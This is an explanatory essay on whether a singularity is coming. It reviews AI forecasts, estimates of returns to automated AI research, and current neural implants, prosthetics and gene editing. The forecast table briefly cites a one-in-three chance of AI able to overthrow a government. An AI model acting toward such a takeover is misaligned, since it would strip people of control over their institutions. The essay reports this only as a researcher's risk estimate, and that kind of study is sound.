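Forecasters did better on the questions about the end of 2025 reviewed in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. Their median forecast for FrontierMath was 40 percent, and the actual score was 40.7. They were about 13 points too low on a test of simple computer use and 20 points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skills. But specific predictions often fail even a year ahead. The annual State of AI Report keeps a public record of its forecasts for the following year. Of 69 made between 2018 and 2025, 33 came true, 13 partly came true and 23 did not.

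Forecasters have been more accurate about the economy. Most, including Todd, expected no large effect on output or employment by now, and there has been none. In *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, Hanania therefore separates the prediction that AI will improve very quickly, which has come true, from the prediction that it will transform the world, which has not. Kurzweil defines the singularity as an irreversible transformation of human life, so a singularity in his sense would require the second prediction to come true.

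### Current forecasts and what they date

Forecasts made in 2026 range from 2027 to 2040 and beyond, but they refer to different events, which the table lists beside the dates. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence. Shane Legg is a co-founder of Google DeepMind, and Ege Erdil is an AI researcher who expects slower progress than Kokotajlo does.

| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
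| Paul Christiano | AI much better than people at almost everything and able to overthrow a government | 1 in 3 within a year, if nobody slows down |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | An intelligence explosion that produces AI more competent than any human expert | Over 50% before 2029 |
| Ege Erdil | The same | About 20% before 2029 |
| Ege Erdil | Full automation | Median of 2040 |
| Shane Legg | "Minimal AGI", which can do the cognitive tasks that most people typically do | 50% by 2028 |
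| Shane Legg | Full AGI, which also matches exceptional human achievements | Three to six years after minimal AGI |
| Demis Hassabis | AI with all human cognitive abilities, including the highest creativity | 2028 or 2029 |
| Dwarkesh Patel | Superintelligence | By 2030 |
| Gary Marcus | AGI as Hassabis defines it | Not this decade |

For years, Legg has expected AGI around 2028. In AI Business' 2024 article *DeepMind Co-founder*, he gave it even odds by 2028 but said practical deployment was decades away because costs had to fall and robotics had to mature. In September 2026, he still gave minimal AGI even odds, according to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*.

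Legg has also proposed a two-stage test for minimal AGI. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*, a system would first have to pass tests of all the typical human cognitive tasks. Teams with full access to the system would then spend months looking for a task it fails.

Legg's even odds by 2028 and Erdil's median of 2040 could both be right, since a system could do the cognitive tasks of a typical person in 2027 while people still did most physical work and the hardest research for another decade. The disagreement between Erdil and Kokotajlo is easier to measure because they discussed the same event. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that both considered the gap between their estimates of 20 percent and just over 50 percent fairly small. Comparing Kokotajlo's expectation of superintelligence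 in 2027 with Erdil's median for full automation makes their dates seem much further apart.

Matching the definitions can also reveal a disagreement. Hassabis's AGI closely resembles Legg's full AGI, which would arrive between about 2031 and 2034 if minimal AGI came in 2028. Hassabis used to agree. In January 2026 he expected his version in five to ten years and said current systems were nowhere near it, according to Marcus's *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis*. By October he had moved it to two to three years away, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*. The two founders of the same company now differ by several years about much the same event. Marcus accepts Hassabis's definition but prefers his January forecast, so their dispute is about the speed of progress.

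Some forecasts also depend on what people decide to do. Christiano's one-in-three estimate, reported in *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), applies only if AI companies continue at full speed. Christiano wants them to pause work on better algorithms. If they did so and superintelligence did not arrive in 2027, that would not show his estimate was wrong. Patel himself forecasts superintelligence by 2030 in an essay that he defends in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026). He argues there that people who think today's models could already automate all office work overlook how poorly the models learn on the job.

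A forecast about AGI can come true even if no one has built AGI. *2025 in AI predictions* quotes the journalist Kevin Roose, who expected one or more companies to claim, probably in 2026 or 2027, that they had built it. Executives at Nvidia and OpenAI had made such claims by September 2026, as Roose predicted, though Legg called them premature.

### How much AI research AI can do

The intelligence explosion that Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree about requires AI to take over the work of AI researchers. AI companies already report that AI speeds up their research, but Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, points out that each company publishes different statistics and that it is unclear which statistics matter most for forecasting an explosion. Even if AI automated a large share of research tasks, the speedup would be limited, because the tasks left to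 people would become the kind of bottleneck that Thorstad describes.

METR's time horizon, the length of task that AI completes about half the time, offers a more consistent record. In METR's updated results, cited by Tadepalli, the horizon doubled every 196 days between 2019 and 2025, but every 131 days from 2023 onwards. At the slower rate, the horizon grows about 3.6-fold a year, and at the faster rate about 6.9-fold.

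AI systems are nearing the limit of what METR's tests can measure, however. Ord notes that METR warns against using them to estimate horizons beyond 16 hours, the length of the longest tasks in the tests. Other measurements are not fully public. According to Tadepalli, Anthropic divided its research into 378 types of task and rated how far AI had automated each, but published only the overall shares.

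Interviews can add to these figures researchers' reasons for expecting the feedback to be strong or weak. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (March 2026) interviewed 25 researchers. Seven worked at the leading AI companies, four had previously worked there, nine were academics, and the rest came from other companies or non-profits. Twenty considered automated AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Seventeen expected AI to progress from helping with code to doing research by itself.

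The researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often expected major obstacles. Only two of the 25 researchers clearly rejected the idea that AI could improve itself recursively, but 16 expressed some doubt about explosive growth for technical reasons. Eleven mentioned limits on computing power and five mentioned data. Fifteen distinguished between carrying out research and coming up with good ideas for it, and they often expected the ideas to be harder to automate. Two of them thought AI could already produce plenty of ideas but would struggle to tell the good ones from the bad.

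The participants offered competing explanations for the divide between companies and universities. Company researchers said they had seen confident predictions of failure turn out wrong. Sceptics replied that companies have an incentive to exaggerate because they have to impress investors. People who strongly believe in rapid progress are also more likely to join such a company. Academics face the opposite pressure, since some colleagues regard talk of an intelligence explosion as a sign of a crank.

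The sample is too small and selective to show what AI researchers in general believe. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and ten of the 25 who took part came through personal contacts or recommendations. The interviews took place in August and September 2025, before most of the recent advances in mathematics. One participant suggested watching for a time horizon of 40 hours, which he thought was about five doublings away. At METR's faster rate, five doublings take about 21 months, so the horizon would reach 40 hours in mid-2027.

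Half of the 20 participants with a clear view expected companies to keep models that can do AI research for their own use, and a fifth expected a public release. If companies do keep these models to themselves, outside researchers will have less to measure just as the feedback becomes stronger.

### Estimates of the returns to research

AI could do most AI research without causing an explosion, because each advance might be harder to find than the last. To estimate which effect is stronger, researchers usually calculate this ratio:

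Returns ratio = doublings of AI efficiency ÷ doublings of cumulative research effort

Efficiency is the amount of useful work an AI system gets from a given amount of computing power. The ratio is the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of research effort. If it is above 1, each doubling of effort more than doubles the AI labour available for the next round, and progress accelerates even with a fixed stock of chips. The ratio corresponds to λ/β in Jones's model of research, not to the returns exponent r.

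Tadepalli, an economist, estimates that efficiency grows about 2.5-fold a year and that the research staff of leading AI companies grows about 2.4-fold. These rates are 1.33 and 1.24 doublings a year, a ratio of 1.07. The table compares this ratio with earlier estimates by Daniel Eth, Tom Davidson and others, as Tadepalli reports them.

| Estimate | Evidence | Central value | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
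| Eth and Davidson, 2025 | Several areas of AI | none given | 1 to 4 |
| Davidson and Houlden, 2025 | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill, 2025 | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill, 2025 | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Erdil and colleagues, 2024 | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Tadepalli, 2026 | Mainly the cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

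Most of the central values are above 1, but four of the six ranges extend well below it. The estimates are also probably too high, because companies were buying far more computing power for experiments while they were hiring researchers, and some of the gains in efficiency must have come from that computing power. The computing power used for the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year, according to Genewein and colleagues. If research effort depended equally on staff and on computing power growing at that rate, it would have grown about threefold a year, and Tadepalli's ratio would fall from 1.07 to about 0.8.

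In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026), Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek use a broader model in which AI is one sector of the economy and discoveries in one sector help research in others. Better chips, for example, could sustain growth that software alone could not. As Ord explains, they consider AI that already does research as well as people and measure its progress by efficiency, which leaves out any gains in intelligence.

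Tadepalli does not assume that AI can already do all research, and he separates efficiency from capability, which he defines as the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. He objects that the usual model treats quantity as a substitute for quality, which implies that enough first-year computer science students could together outdo one of the best researchers in the field. In his model, an explosion requires progress in both efficiency and capability. If AI becomes more efficient but can't do new tasks, the work left to people limits the pace of research. If AI can do more tasks but becomes no more efficient, companies have to spread the same computing power over more work.

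Nobody has a complete list of research tasks, so Tadepalli estimates capability from METR's time horizon. He assumes that a model can do every task shorter than its horizon and none longer. He uses the lengths of 96 METR tasks to estimate how research divides between short and long tasks. By his estimate, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 percent of the work that only people could do before. If people still did half of all research, their share would fall to 20 percent after one doubling and 8 percent after two.

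The capability ratio is then:

Capability returns = (k × s × h) / ((1 − σ) × staff growth)

Here k (1.31) describes how quickly long tasks become rarer, h (1.93) is the growth rate of the horizon, and s (0.46) is the share of that growth due to better software rather than more computing power. The elasticity σ (0.61) measures how easily progress on one research task can make up for a lack of progress on another. With staff growth of 0.86, the result is about 3.5, above the threshold of 1. The growth rates for the horizon and staff are continuously compounded.

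In Tadepalli's central estimates, both capability and efficiency improve fast enough for an explosion, though efficiency only barely does. He ran 200,000 simulations with different plausible inputs, and an explosion occurred in 49 percent of them. In another 37 percent, capability improved fast enough but efficiency did not. He warns that 49 percent is not the probability of an explosion, because the figure depends on the ranges he chose for the inputs.

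Efficiency is the main source of uncertainty. Tadepalli combines four estimates of how fast it grows. Dividing each by the same growth in staff gives a ratio of 1.36 for the falling cost of running language models, 1.15 for the computing power needed to train them, and 1.07 for computer vision. The fourth estimate, which counts only improvements that help small and large models equally, gives about 0.1. Genewein and colleagues cite measurements of training efficiency growing threefold to sixfold a year, which would imply ratios from 1.3 to 2.1.

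The capability estimate is less certain than its distance from the threshold suggests. METR's tasks are mostly software work with checkable results, and they may not resemble the research that people still do. If AI can complete a ten-hour programming task but can't choose a good experiment in ten minutes, task length is a poor measure of how much research AI still can't do. Tadepalli's model also omits the need for computing power to run experiments, which could stop an explosion, and the possibility that AI will choose research directions better than any person, which could speed one up.

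### What measurements over a limited range can support

Better data would narrow these ranges, but as Ord argues, it could not settle whether there will be a finite-time singularity, because that also depends on returns at capability levels AI has not yet reached.

Suppose that AI capability starts at 1 and grows at an initial rate of 50 percent a year, compounded continuously. If the returns exponent is 1.2, capability rises a thousandfold in about 7.5 years and is on course to become infinite ten years from the start. If the exponent then falls to 0.9 and stays there, capability never becomes infinite. If the exponent is instead 0.9 from the start, the thousandfold rise takes about 20 years, and percentage growth slows throughout. If a new method then raises the exponent to 1.2 permanently, capability becomes infinite about 20 years later. In both cases, a researcher who extrapolated from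 perfect data on the thousandfold rise would be wrong about whether capability becomes infinite.

Measured returns are still some evidence for or against an explosion, and Ord recommends also tracking whether they are rising or falling. A ratio that fell from 1.5 to 1.1 over three years would be weaker evidence for an explosion than one that rose from 0.8 to 1.1, even though both end at 1.1. When estimates are as close to the threshold as Tadepalli's are for efficiency, even good measurements may not show whether the true value is above or below it.

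The same data are more useful for predicting finite gains over short periods. Todd expects AI to complete tasks about six hours long 80 percent of the time at the end of 2026. By the end of 2027, that length would reach about 22 hours if it grew at the 2019 to 2025 rate, or about 41 hours at the faster rate since 2023. METR would need longer tasks to distinguish between these two rates, but the results could prove a forecaster wrong within a year.

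## What prosthetics and neural implants can do

Kurzweil's singularity requires more than capable AI, because he expects people to merge with AI through links to their brains. Devices that connect to the nervous system already exist, and some work very well, but engineers built nearly all of them to restore a lost function. How relevant they are to a merger depends on how they compare with healthy bodies and whether a device that restores an ability can also exceed it.

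### A leg under its wearer's control

Most powered artificial legs follow a program. Sensors detect which part of a step the wearer is in, and the leg plays back a suitable movement. Hugh Herr's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology wanted the wearer's nervous system to control the ankle throughout the step, and began by changing how the amputation is done.

Leg muscles work in pairs. When the calf muscle contracts, the shin muscle stretches, and sense organs in both send signals that the brain uses to work out the foot's position. A standard amputation separates the pair. In the group's operation, surgeons join the two muscles inside the stump so that one stretches again when the other contracts, and the muscles give the wearer the feeling of movement. When the wearer tries to move the missing foot, electrodes on the skin pick up the electrical activity of both muscles, and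 a small computer converts it into a turning force at a motorised ankle.

*Continuous neural control of a bionic limb restores biomimetic gait after amputation* (Song, Hsieh and colleagues, 2024) compared seven people who had this operation with seven who had a standard amputation, matched for age, height, weight and time since surgery. All 14 wore the same bionic leg and had about six hours of practice. The people with joined muscles reached an average top walking speed of 1.78 metres per second, against 1.26 for the others. In an earlier study, people with intact legs reached 1.81 when walking fast. The joined muscles provided only about 18 percent of the natural sensory signal, so restoring a small part of the lost feeling was enough to restore most of the speed.

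Nobody fell or had any other adverse event during the tests. But the groups were small, and the researchers could not assign people to an operation at random. The leg is also less like a natural one than walking speed alone would suggest. The ankle's peak power was 65 percent of normal, and nobody tried sprinting, jumping or balancing on one leg. However, evidence for the approach comes from more than one laboratory. *Continuous volitional control of a bionic leg supports diverse walking patterns* (Damonte, Avanci Gaudio and colleagues, 2026) reported similar control both in people with joined muscles and in people whose artificial leg attaches directly to the bone.

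### A chip under the retina

Unlike the leg, which reads signals from the body, a retinal implant sends signals into it. Advanced macular degeneration, a common disease of old age, kills the light-sensing cells at the centre of the retina but leaves many of the nerve cells behind them alive. The PRIMA system stimulates these remaining cells. A camera on a pair of glasses records the scene, and the glasses project a processed image into the eye as near-infrared light. A chip two millimetres square, which surgeons place under the retina, converts this light into pulses of current through 378 pixels. The cells' response then travels along the optic nerve. The light also powers the chip, so it needs no wires.

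In *Vision Restoration with the PRIMA System in Geographic Atrophy Due to AMD*, Holz, Le Mer and colleagues (2025) gave the implant to 38 people with an average age of 79. A year later the researchers could test 32 of them, and 26 of those could read at least ten more letters on an eye chart than before the operation. The average gain was about 25 letters. At home, 27 of the 32 used the system to read letters, numbers or words.

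Much of this gain came from magnification. Without zoom, the average visual acuity through the chip was 20/417, meaning a person must stand 20 feet from a letter that a normal eye can read from 417 feet. That is about as sharp as the participants' remaining sight at the edges of the damaged area. With zoom and higher contrast, some could read print at the 20/42 level, but enlarging a scene tenfold leaves only a tenth of its width in view. The trial had no control group, and participants took the eye test before surgery without zoom. Magnifiers and implanted telescopes typically add about 12 letters, so the chip probably works better, but only a direct comparison could show by how much.

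Nineteen participants, half of the total, had 26 serious adverse events between them. The most common was raised pressure in the eye, and others included bleeding and tears or holes in the retina. Most cleared up within two months, and none was life-threatening. The damaged area of the retina grew by 8.5 square millimetres in the treated eyes and by 2.5 in the untreated ones, a difference Holz and colleagues attribute to the surgery. Natural vision did not get worse on average. Science Corporation, the American company behind PRIMA, helped fund the trial and analysed its data.

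### Implants that decode speech and movement

When a person speaks, the brain's motor cortex sends commands to the lips, tongue and throat. Amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS) destroys the nerve cells that carry these commands to the muscles, but the cortex remains active when a patient tries to talk.

*Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) describes a man with ALS who had 256 electrodes in this region. As he tries to speak, the electrodes record the firing of nearby neurons. Every 80 milliseconds, a neural network estimates which speech sound he is attempting. A language model then picks the most likely words from a vocabulary of 125,000, and a synthetic voice modelled on his own can read them aloud.

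Over almost two years, he used the system at home for more than 3,800 hours. He produced nearly two million words, at an average of 56 a minute, and kept a full-time job. Before the implant, he communicated at about seven words a minute through an expert interpreter. The paper's main accuracy figure, above 99 percent of words, comes from tests in which he repeated set sentences aloud at about 31 words a minute. In daily use, 53 percent of his sentences came out exactly right the first time, and he corrected another 13 percent. Wires through his skin connect him to a cart of computers, and a carer needs about 20 minutes each day to set up the equipment. The paper covers one person and gives no safety results.

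Newer devices remove the wires. In September, the American company Paradromics (2026) announced that its first participant had talked to her grandchildren by phone through a fully implanted device. Entrepreneur's *She Couldn’t Speak Until a Revolutionary Brain Implant* reports that the device also worked when she only imagined speaking.

Implants can decode attempted hand movements in the same way and use them to move a cursor. Researchers measure the result in bits per second, which combines speed and accuracy. On a grid of 196 squares, each correct choice is worth about 7.6 bits. The man with ALS achieved 2.9 bits per second, or one correct choice about every 2.6 seconds. With an eye tracker, which requires no surgery, he achieved only 0.8 on the same grid. But with larger squares, he achieved 2.6 bits per second with the eye tracker and 1.7 with the implant.

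Neuralink, Musk's implant company, has reached much higher rates. *50 tysięcy godzin pracy ludzkiego mózgu nauczyło Neuralink nowej sztuczki* (Łysoń, 2026) reports that one participant set a record of 11.32 bits per second, up from an earlier 10.39. *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (Tesla North, 2026) reports that Neuralink puts ordinary mouse use at 8 to 10 bits per second and conversational speech at 140 words a minute.

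Typing implants fall in between. Brown University's *Brain computer interface enables rapid communication for two people with paralysis* (2026) describes a device that decodes attempted finger movements as keystrokes. The faster of its two users typed 22 words a minute, with 1.6 percent of the words wrong. Able-bodied people his age average 27.3 words a minute on a smartphone (Blackwell, 2026).

| Device | Measure | Result | Unimpaired people | Result as a share of normal |
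|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bionic leg | Top walking speed | 1.78 m/s | 1.81 m/s | 98% |
| PRIMA, no zoom | Visual acuity | 20/417 | 20/20 | 5% |
| PRIMA, best with zoom | Visual acuity | 20/42 | 20/20 | 48% |
| Speech implant | Words a minute | 56 | 140 | 40% |
| Typing implant | Words a minute | 22 | 27.3 (smartphone) | 81% |
| Neuralink cursor | Bits per second | 11.32 | 8 to 10 | 113% to 142% |

Only the cursor result exceeds normal function, and the reported record is only a modest improvement on a mouse that costs a few pounds. The comparison favours the implant because it sets a practised participant's best run against typical mouse users. A comparison with professional players of fast computer games would be fairer. Łysoń also warns that laboratories use different cursor tasks, so their scores are not directly comparable.

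### From restoration to enhancement

Transhumanists can reply that these are early devices, and that restoration and enhancement use the same interface. Once a device can read a person's intention to move, it can control a machine as strong or as fast as engineers can build. In *Future think*, an essay on augmenting the brain, the neuroscientist Zehr (2015) argues that techniques for restoring lost function can also extend the abilities of healthy people.

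Herr's leg provides some support for this. Its software limits the force at the ankle to what human muscles could produce. Engineers could raise that limit and fit a larger motor without changing how the leg connects to the wearer. Zehr's own examples bear more directly on thinking. Researchers first used magnetic stimulation through the skull to study and diagnose nerve damage, and later used it to improve attention in healthy people. In rats, an implant that recorded and stimulated the hippocampus, a region essential to memory, made up for a memory deficit and also improved memory. The rat result is better evidence for enhancement than any artificial limb, though improving a rat's performance on a laboratory task is far from improving a person's reasoning.

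The argument sometimes seems stronger because the word "enhancement" is used loosely. Ashouri, Weh and colleagues (2026), in *Neurotechnology through the lens of users*, cite a European Parliament study that defined human enhancement as any technological modification meant to improve individual performance. They count restored functions as well as new ones. By that definition every prosthesis is already an enhancement, so calling a device an enhancement doesn't imply that it exceeds the normal range.

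Critics say enhancing healthy people is a different problem from restoring lost function, because a healthy person has much more to lose. Herr's method of joining muscles requires an amputation, and the PRIMA chip sits where disease has already destroyed the light-sensing cells. Only the brain implants could give a healthy user something extra without first removing something that works. Even then, the same surgical risk can be worth taking for one person and not for another. A man who could say seven words a minute gained a great deal from brain surgery, but someone who already speaks 140 words a minute would gain nothing from a device that produces 56.

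The size of that risk is still uncertain. Tu (2026), in *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces*, found reports of neurological and wound complications, but the studies were small, sometimes included the same people and often lacked long-term follow-up. Tu concludes that doctors should not treat any current design as generally safe. Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026) reports the company's statement that none of its first 21 participants had a serious adverse event caused by the device, though the implant's threads retracted in the first participant. *Invasive Brain–Computer Interface for Communication*, a 2025 review, found only 29 cases across 15 studies of electrodes placed inside the cortex. If one implant in a hundred caused a stroke, there would still be a 60 percent chance of seeing no strokes among 50 people. Patients with severe paralysis may accept that uncertainty,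 but a regulator would have little reason to accept it for healthy people.

A healthy 25-year-old would also need the device to last for decades. In Card's participant, more than 90 percent of the electrodes on each array still detected neurons after 19 months. Paradromics has four years of stable recordings, but only from two sheep. Its chief medical officer treats durability as a safety issue, because replacing a worn-out implant means another brain operation. A company can also fail before its implants do. Second Sight, which made an earlier retinal implant, stopped supporting it in 2019. Ashouri and colleagues report that users had almost no help until another company took over the technology in 2023.

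The transhumanist argument is therefore strongest on engineering and weakest on whether healthy people would want the devices. A restorative device has to improve on living with the disability, while an enhancing one has to improve on what a healthy person can already do with a phone. Better results in patients would reduce the surgical risk for everyone, but would not by themselves give healthy people a reason to have the operation.

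### How quickly the connection is widening

A large enough increase in capacity might provide that reason. *High performance communication by people with paralysis using an intracortical brain-computer interface* (Pandarinath, Nuyujukian and colleagues, 2017) describes tests with arrays of 96 electrodes, in which the best participant typed nearly eight words a minute. By 2024, Neuralink's implant had over 1,000 electrodes, according to Fortune (2024). The number of electrodes therefore doubled a little more than three times in seven years, or about once every two years.

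Precision Neuroscience (2026), another implant company, says the American BRAIN Initiative once set a target of recording from a million neurons at once. If each electrode followed one neuron, going from 1,000 electrodes to a million would take ten more doublings, or until about 2044 at the same pace. That is close to Kurzweil's date for the singularity, but two devices from different makers do not establish a trend. Precision's own array in 2026 has up to 1,024 channels, and Paradromics' first human implant has just over 400. By Kurzweil's count, a million neurons would be only one in 100,000 of the brain's total. Implants that send signals into the nervous system also have far to go. A chip the size of PRIMA's would need about 160,000 pixels, instead of 378, to match 20/20 vision without zoom.

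More electrodes do not produce a proportional gain in speed. Live in the Future's *110 Characters Per Minute, 1.6% Errors* notes that the faster user of the typing implant had 384 electrodes and the slower one 128, but the two also had different conditions. Card's participant averaged 56 words a minute by speech, seven times the speed of the best typist in the 2017 study, with less than three times as many electrodes as one of the 2017 arrays. Much of that gain came from decoding whole words of attempted speech instead of having people point at letters. Neuralink's latest cursor record came after new software was trained on 50,000 hours of brain recordings.

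Musk expects far more, and in Tesla North's *Neuralink Summer 2025 Update* (2025) he compares the hardware's effect on the brain to the change from a 56-kilobit modem to broadband. Paradromics' *Clinical Study* already reports more than 200 bits per second, measured over ten months after implantation. The company's first human participant received the device only in June 2026, so that figure must come from animals. It measures how much information the hardware can carry, which doesn't tell us how much a person can deliberately send.

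Ordinary speech carries little information per second. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, estimated that English text carries roughly one bit per letter. At five letters a word, conversation at 140 words a minute comes to about 12 bits per second, and the speech implant's 56 words a minute to about five. Mouse use and Neuralink's record are also near ten bits per second, although a bit of cursor control is not quite equivalent to a bit of text. If muscles were the main limit, an implant that bypasses them should eventually be much faster than hands and voices, but none has been so far. The cause may be imperfect decoding, or people may be unable to decide what to say or select much faster than this. If the limit is how fast people decide, a higher-capacity implant would not help them communicate much faster.

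Vance reports in *The Merge* that Musk nevertheless expects humans and machines to become one. Neuralink has already connected an implant to an AI agent. РБК-Україна's *Управління iPhone силою думки* describes a participant who silently addresses the system and dictates a command in his mind, which Grok, the chatbot from Musk's AI company, then carries out on a computer. This restores access to a powerful tool for someone who can't speak or type. But the man and the AI still communicate in words, as anyone with a phone can, and each reasons separately.

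The human trials therefore support a limited kind of merger, in which a person controls a machine almost as directly as their own hand. They don't test whether a machine could take part in someone's thinking, or whether a mind could move to a computer. To take part in thinking, a device would have to read thoughts the person had not yet put into words and write its contribution back into the brain. The speech and cursor implants only read, mostly from regions that control movement, and PRIMA writes only a coarse image to the eye.

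## What gene editing and embryo selection can do

Genetic methods could change how the brain and body develop, whereas implants add a machine to a nervous system that has already formed. Vinge counted improved human biology among his four routes to superhuman intelligence. Doctors can edit the DNA in some of a patient's body cells, a change the patient's children do not inherit. Scientists can edit an embryo, and the person who develops from it can pass the change to their descendants. Parents who use in vitro fertilisation (IVF) can also choose among unedited embryos.

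### Editing a patient's body cells

KJ Muldoon, an American boy, was born with severe CPS1 deficiency, a rare disease in which the liver can't clear ammonia from the blood. His doctors designed a treatment for his particular mutation using a base editor, a tool that changes a single letter of DNA without cutting both strands as the older CRISPR-Cas9 does. Tiny fat particles carried the editor to his liver in three infusions between February and April 2025.

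A year later he was walking and talking. *Children's Hospital of Philadelphia Marks One-Year Anniversary* (2026) reports that he can eat more protein, needs less medication and has had no serious side effects, but his doctor, Rebecca Ahrens-Nicklas, says the treatment "isn't a cure". In mice, the editor had corrected 42 percent of liver cells, according to Fierce Biotech's *FDA illuminates new approval pathway for bespoke gene editing therapies*.

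The main obstacle to repeating this is that many genetic diseases have hundreds of mutations, each affecting few people. In February 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) proposed approving custom treatments on evidence from a few patients, provided that developers know the cause of the disease and can show that the treatment acts on it. The company EveryONE Medicines closed in March, and an anonymous source cited in BioSpace's *Gene therapy leaders aim to help more Baby KJs* blamed the proposal, because each drug would still need its own application. Jensen's *FDA unveils guidance for 'plug and play' gene therapies* (2026) reports that in October the FDA proposed a further framework for therapies that help different groups of patients with the same disease. Ahrens-Nicklas and her colleagues have up to $38.9 million from a federal agency for a programme that includes clinical trials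 in four groups of liver-related disorders, according to the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia (2026).

While KJ was receiving his infusions, a similar attempt in Shanghai killed a six-year-old girl. Retraction Watch (2026) and the magazine *Science* revealed that doctors had put trillions of viruses carrying a custom base editor into her spinal fluid and she died of an immune reaction seven days later. *Girl's undisclosed death in gene-editing trial raises red flags* (McCarthy, 2026) reports that the hospital's ethics board found the death "definitely related" to the treatment but did not publish its finding. According to Excélsior's *Dos niños mueren en ensayos clínicos en China*, her condition affected her development but is not usually fatal, and earlier tests in monkeys had shown liver damage. A second child died later that year in a separate Chinese trial.

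These cases indicate which enhancements body-cell editing might provide. The liver is easy to reach through the blood, and a single change to the PCSK9 gene in liver cells can lower cholesterol. Such an edit could one day bring a healthy adult's cholesterol below the normal range. Intelligence is much harder to change this way because it depends on thousands of genetic variants, the relevant cells are in the brain, and most of the brain's development is over by adulthood. As with brain implants, a healthy person would also have less reason than a patient to take the risk.

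### Editing embryos

An edit made early enough can reach every cell, including brain cells. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited with CRISPR-Cas9. He targeted CCR5, a gene that most strains of HIV need to infect cells, to try to make the girls resistant to the virus. A court sentenced him to three years in prison.

The girls had little to gain from the edit. Their father had HIV, but Almeida and Diogo (2019) point out in *Human enhancement* that treatment had already made the virus undetectable and the risk of infection negligible. Many people therefore regard the edit as enhancement rather than therapy. The loss of CCR5 also seems to make influenza more dangerous. In mice it can improve learning and memory, though nobody knows whether it does in people. Geneticists call these multiple effects of one gene pleiotropy, and they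 make almost any edit hard to evaluate in advance.

CRISPR-Cas9 also proved too crude for embryos, because its cuts can cause the loss of a whole chromosome. Two teams reported in June 2026 that base editing largely avoids this. A Cambridge team led by Kathy Niakan disabled a gene to learn what it does in early development, and a Columbia University team led by Dieter Egli altered genes that affect cholesterol and blood. Both teams still found unintended changes elsewhere in the DNA (Hunt, 2026, *New breakthroughs may bring us closer to gene-edited babies*). Some embryos were also mosaics, in which only some of the cells carried the intended edit. Mosaicism is a particular problem because clinics test an embryo by removing a few cells, which may not match the rest.

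Hurt (2026), in *A New Gene Editing Technique May Reduce Some CRISPR Risks*, reports that Egli's team found the usual genetic instructions for the editor harmed the embryos, and that many more survived when the team injected the finished protein instead. The team still called clinical use "premature".

### What editing many genes might do

Common diseases and most traits depend on many genetic variants with small effects. Visscher, Gyngell and colleagues (2025), in *Heritable polygenic editing*, calculated what would happen if scientists could edit several of these variants in one embryo. They assumed that a person's liability to a disease is the sum of genetic and other influences, and that the person falls ill if this liability exceeds a threshold. The last column below shows the drop in average liability, in standard deviations, that their results imply.

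| Disease | Lifetime risk without editing | Lifetime risk after ten edits | Implied drop in liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 2 diabetes | 10% | 0.2% | 1.6 |
| Alzheimer's disease | 5% | under 0.6% | 0.9 |
| Schizophrenia | 1% | 0.1% | 0.8 |
| Major depression | 15% | 9% | 0.3 |

For diabetes, the threshold lies 1.28 standard deviations above average liability, and 10 percent of people exceed it. The edits lower the average, so the threshold is then about 2.88 standard deviations above it, and only 0.2 percent of people exceed it. A moderate shift in liability can therefore remove nearly all cases. The edits work so well for diabetes because some rare variants protect strongly against it, and most embryos lack them.

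The results depend on several assumptions that Visscher and colleagues set out. They treated variants statistically associated with a disease as its causes, but many only lie near the real cause on the same stretch of DNA. If the two most important of the ten variants for heart disease were not causal, the predicted reduction in risk would fall from 32-fold to 9.5-fold. The variants' effects could also change over the child's life with diet, medicine and other conditions. If future genetic influences on diabetes had a correlation of only 0.5 with today's, the drop in liability would halve and the risk after editing would be about 1.9 percent instead of 0.2 percent.

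Nobody can yet make so many precise edits in an embryo. Visscher and colleagues think that in about 30 years it may be possible to edit tens or hundreds of variants. In a comment published with their paper, Shai Carmi, Hank Greely and Kevin Mitchell called editing embryos to prevent disease unsafe and unproven. Laurie Zoloth, an ethicist whom Hunt quotes, doubts that such editing would be needed, since drugs may well be able to treat heart disease completely by the time an edited child is old enough to get it.

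Visscher and colleagues consider intelligence a conceivable target but did not model it. Their figures allow a rough calculation. A typical variant shifts a trait by less than about 1 percent of a standard deviation, or 0.15 points on an IQ scale with a standard deviation of 15. Changing both copies would add at most 0.3 points, so a gain of 15 points would take at least 50 edits. If each edit had a 95 percent chance of working cleanly, all 50 would succeed in 8 percent of embryos, compared with 60 percent for the ten edits in the disease model.

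A further danger of large changes is that variants with big effects may often be harmful in some other way, since evolution tends to keep them rare. Visscher and colleagues suggest that editors could copy only combinations that already occur naturally. For example, about one person in two billion has all ten protective variants against Alzheimer's disease, so a few people alive today may have them. That rule would reduce the risk but also rule out minds beyond any that have existed.

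### Companies and the law

Several American companies want to edit embryos despite these problems. Reports in 2025 named Preventive, Bootstrap Bio and Manhattan Genomics. Truthdig's *The Push for Artificial Inheritance* reports that Manhattan Genomics closed in March 2026 and that its co-founder Cathy Tie started another company, Origin Genomics. Origin tests its gene editors on stem cells from donated embryos, and Tie says the company is interested only in preventing disease.

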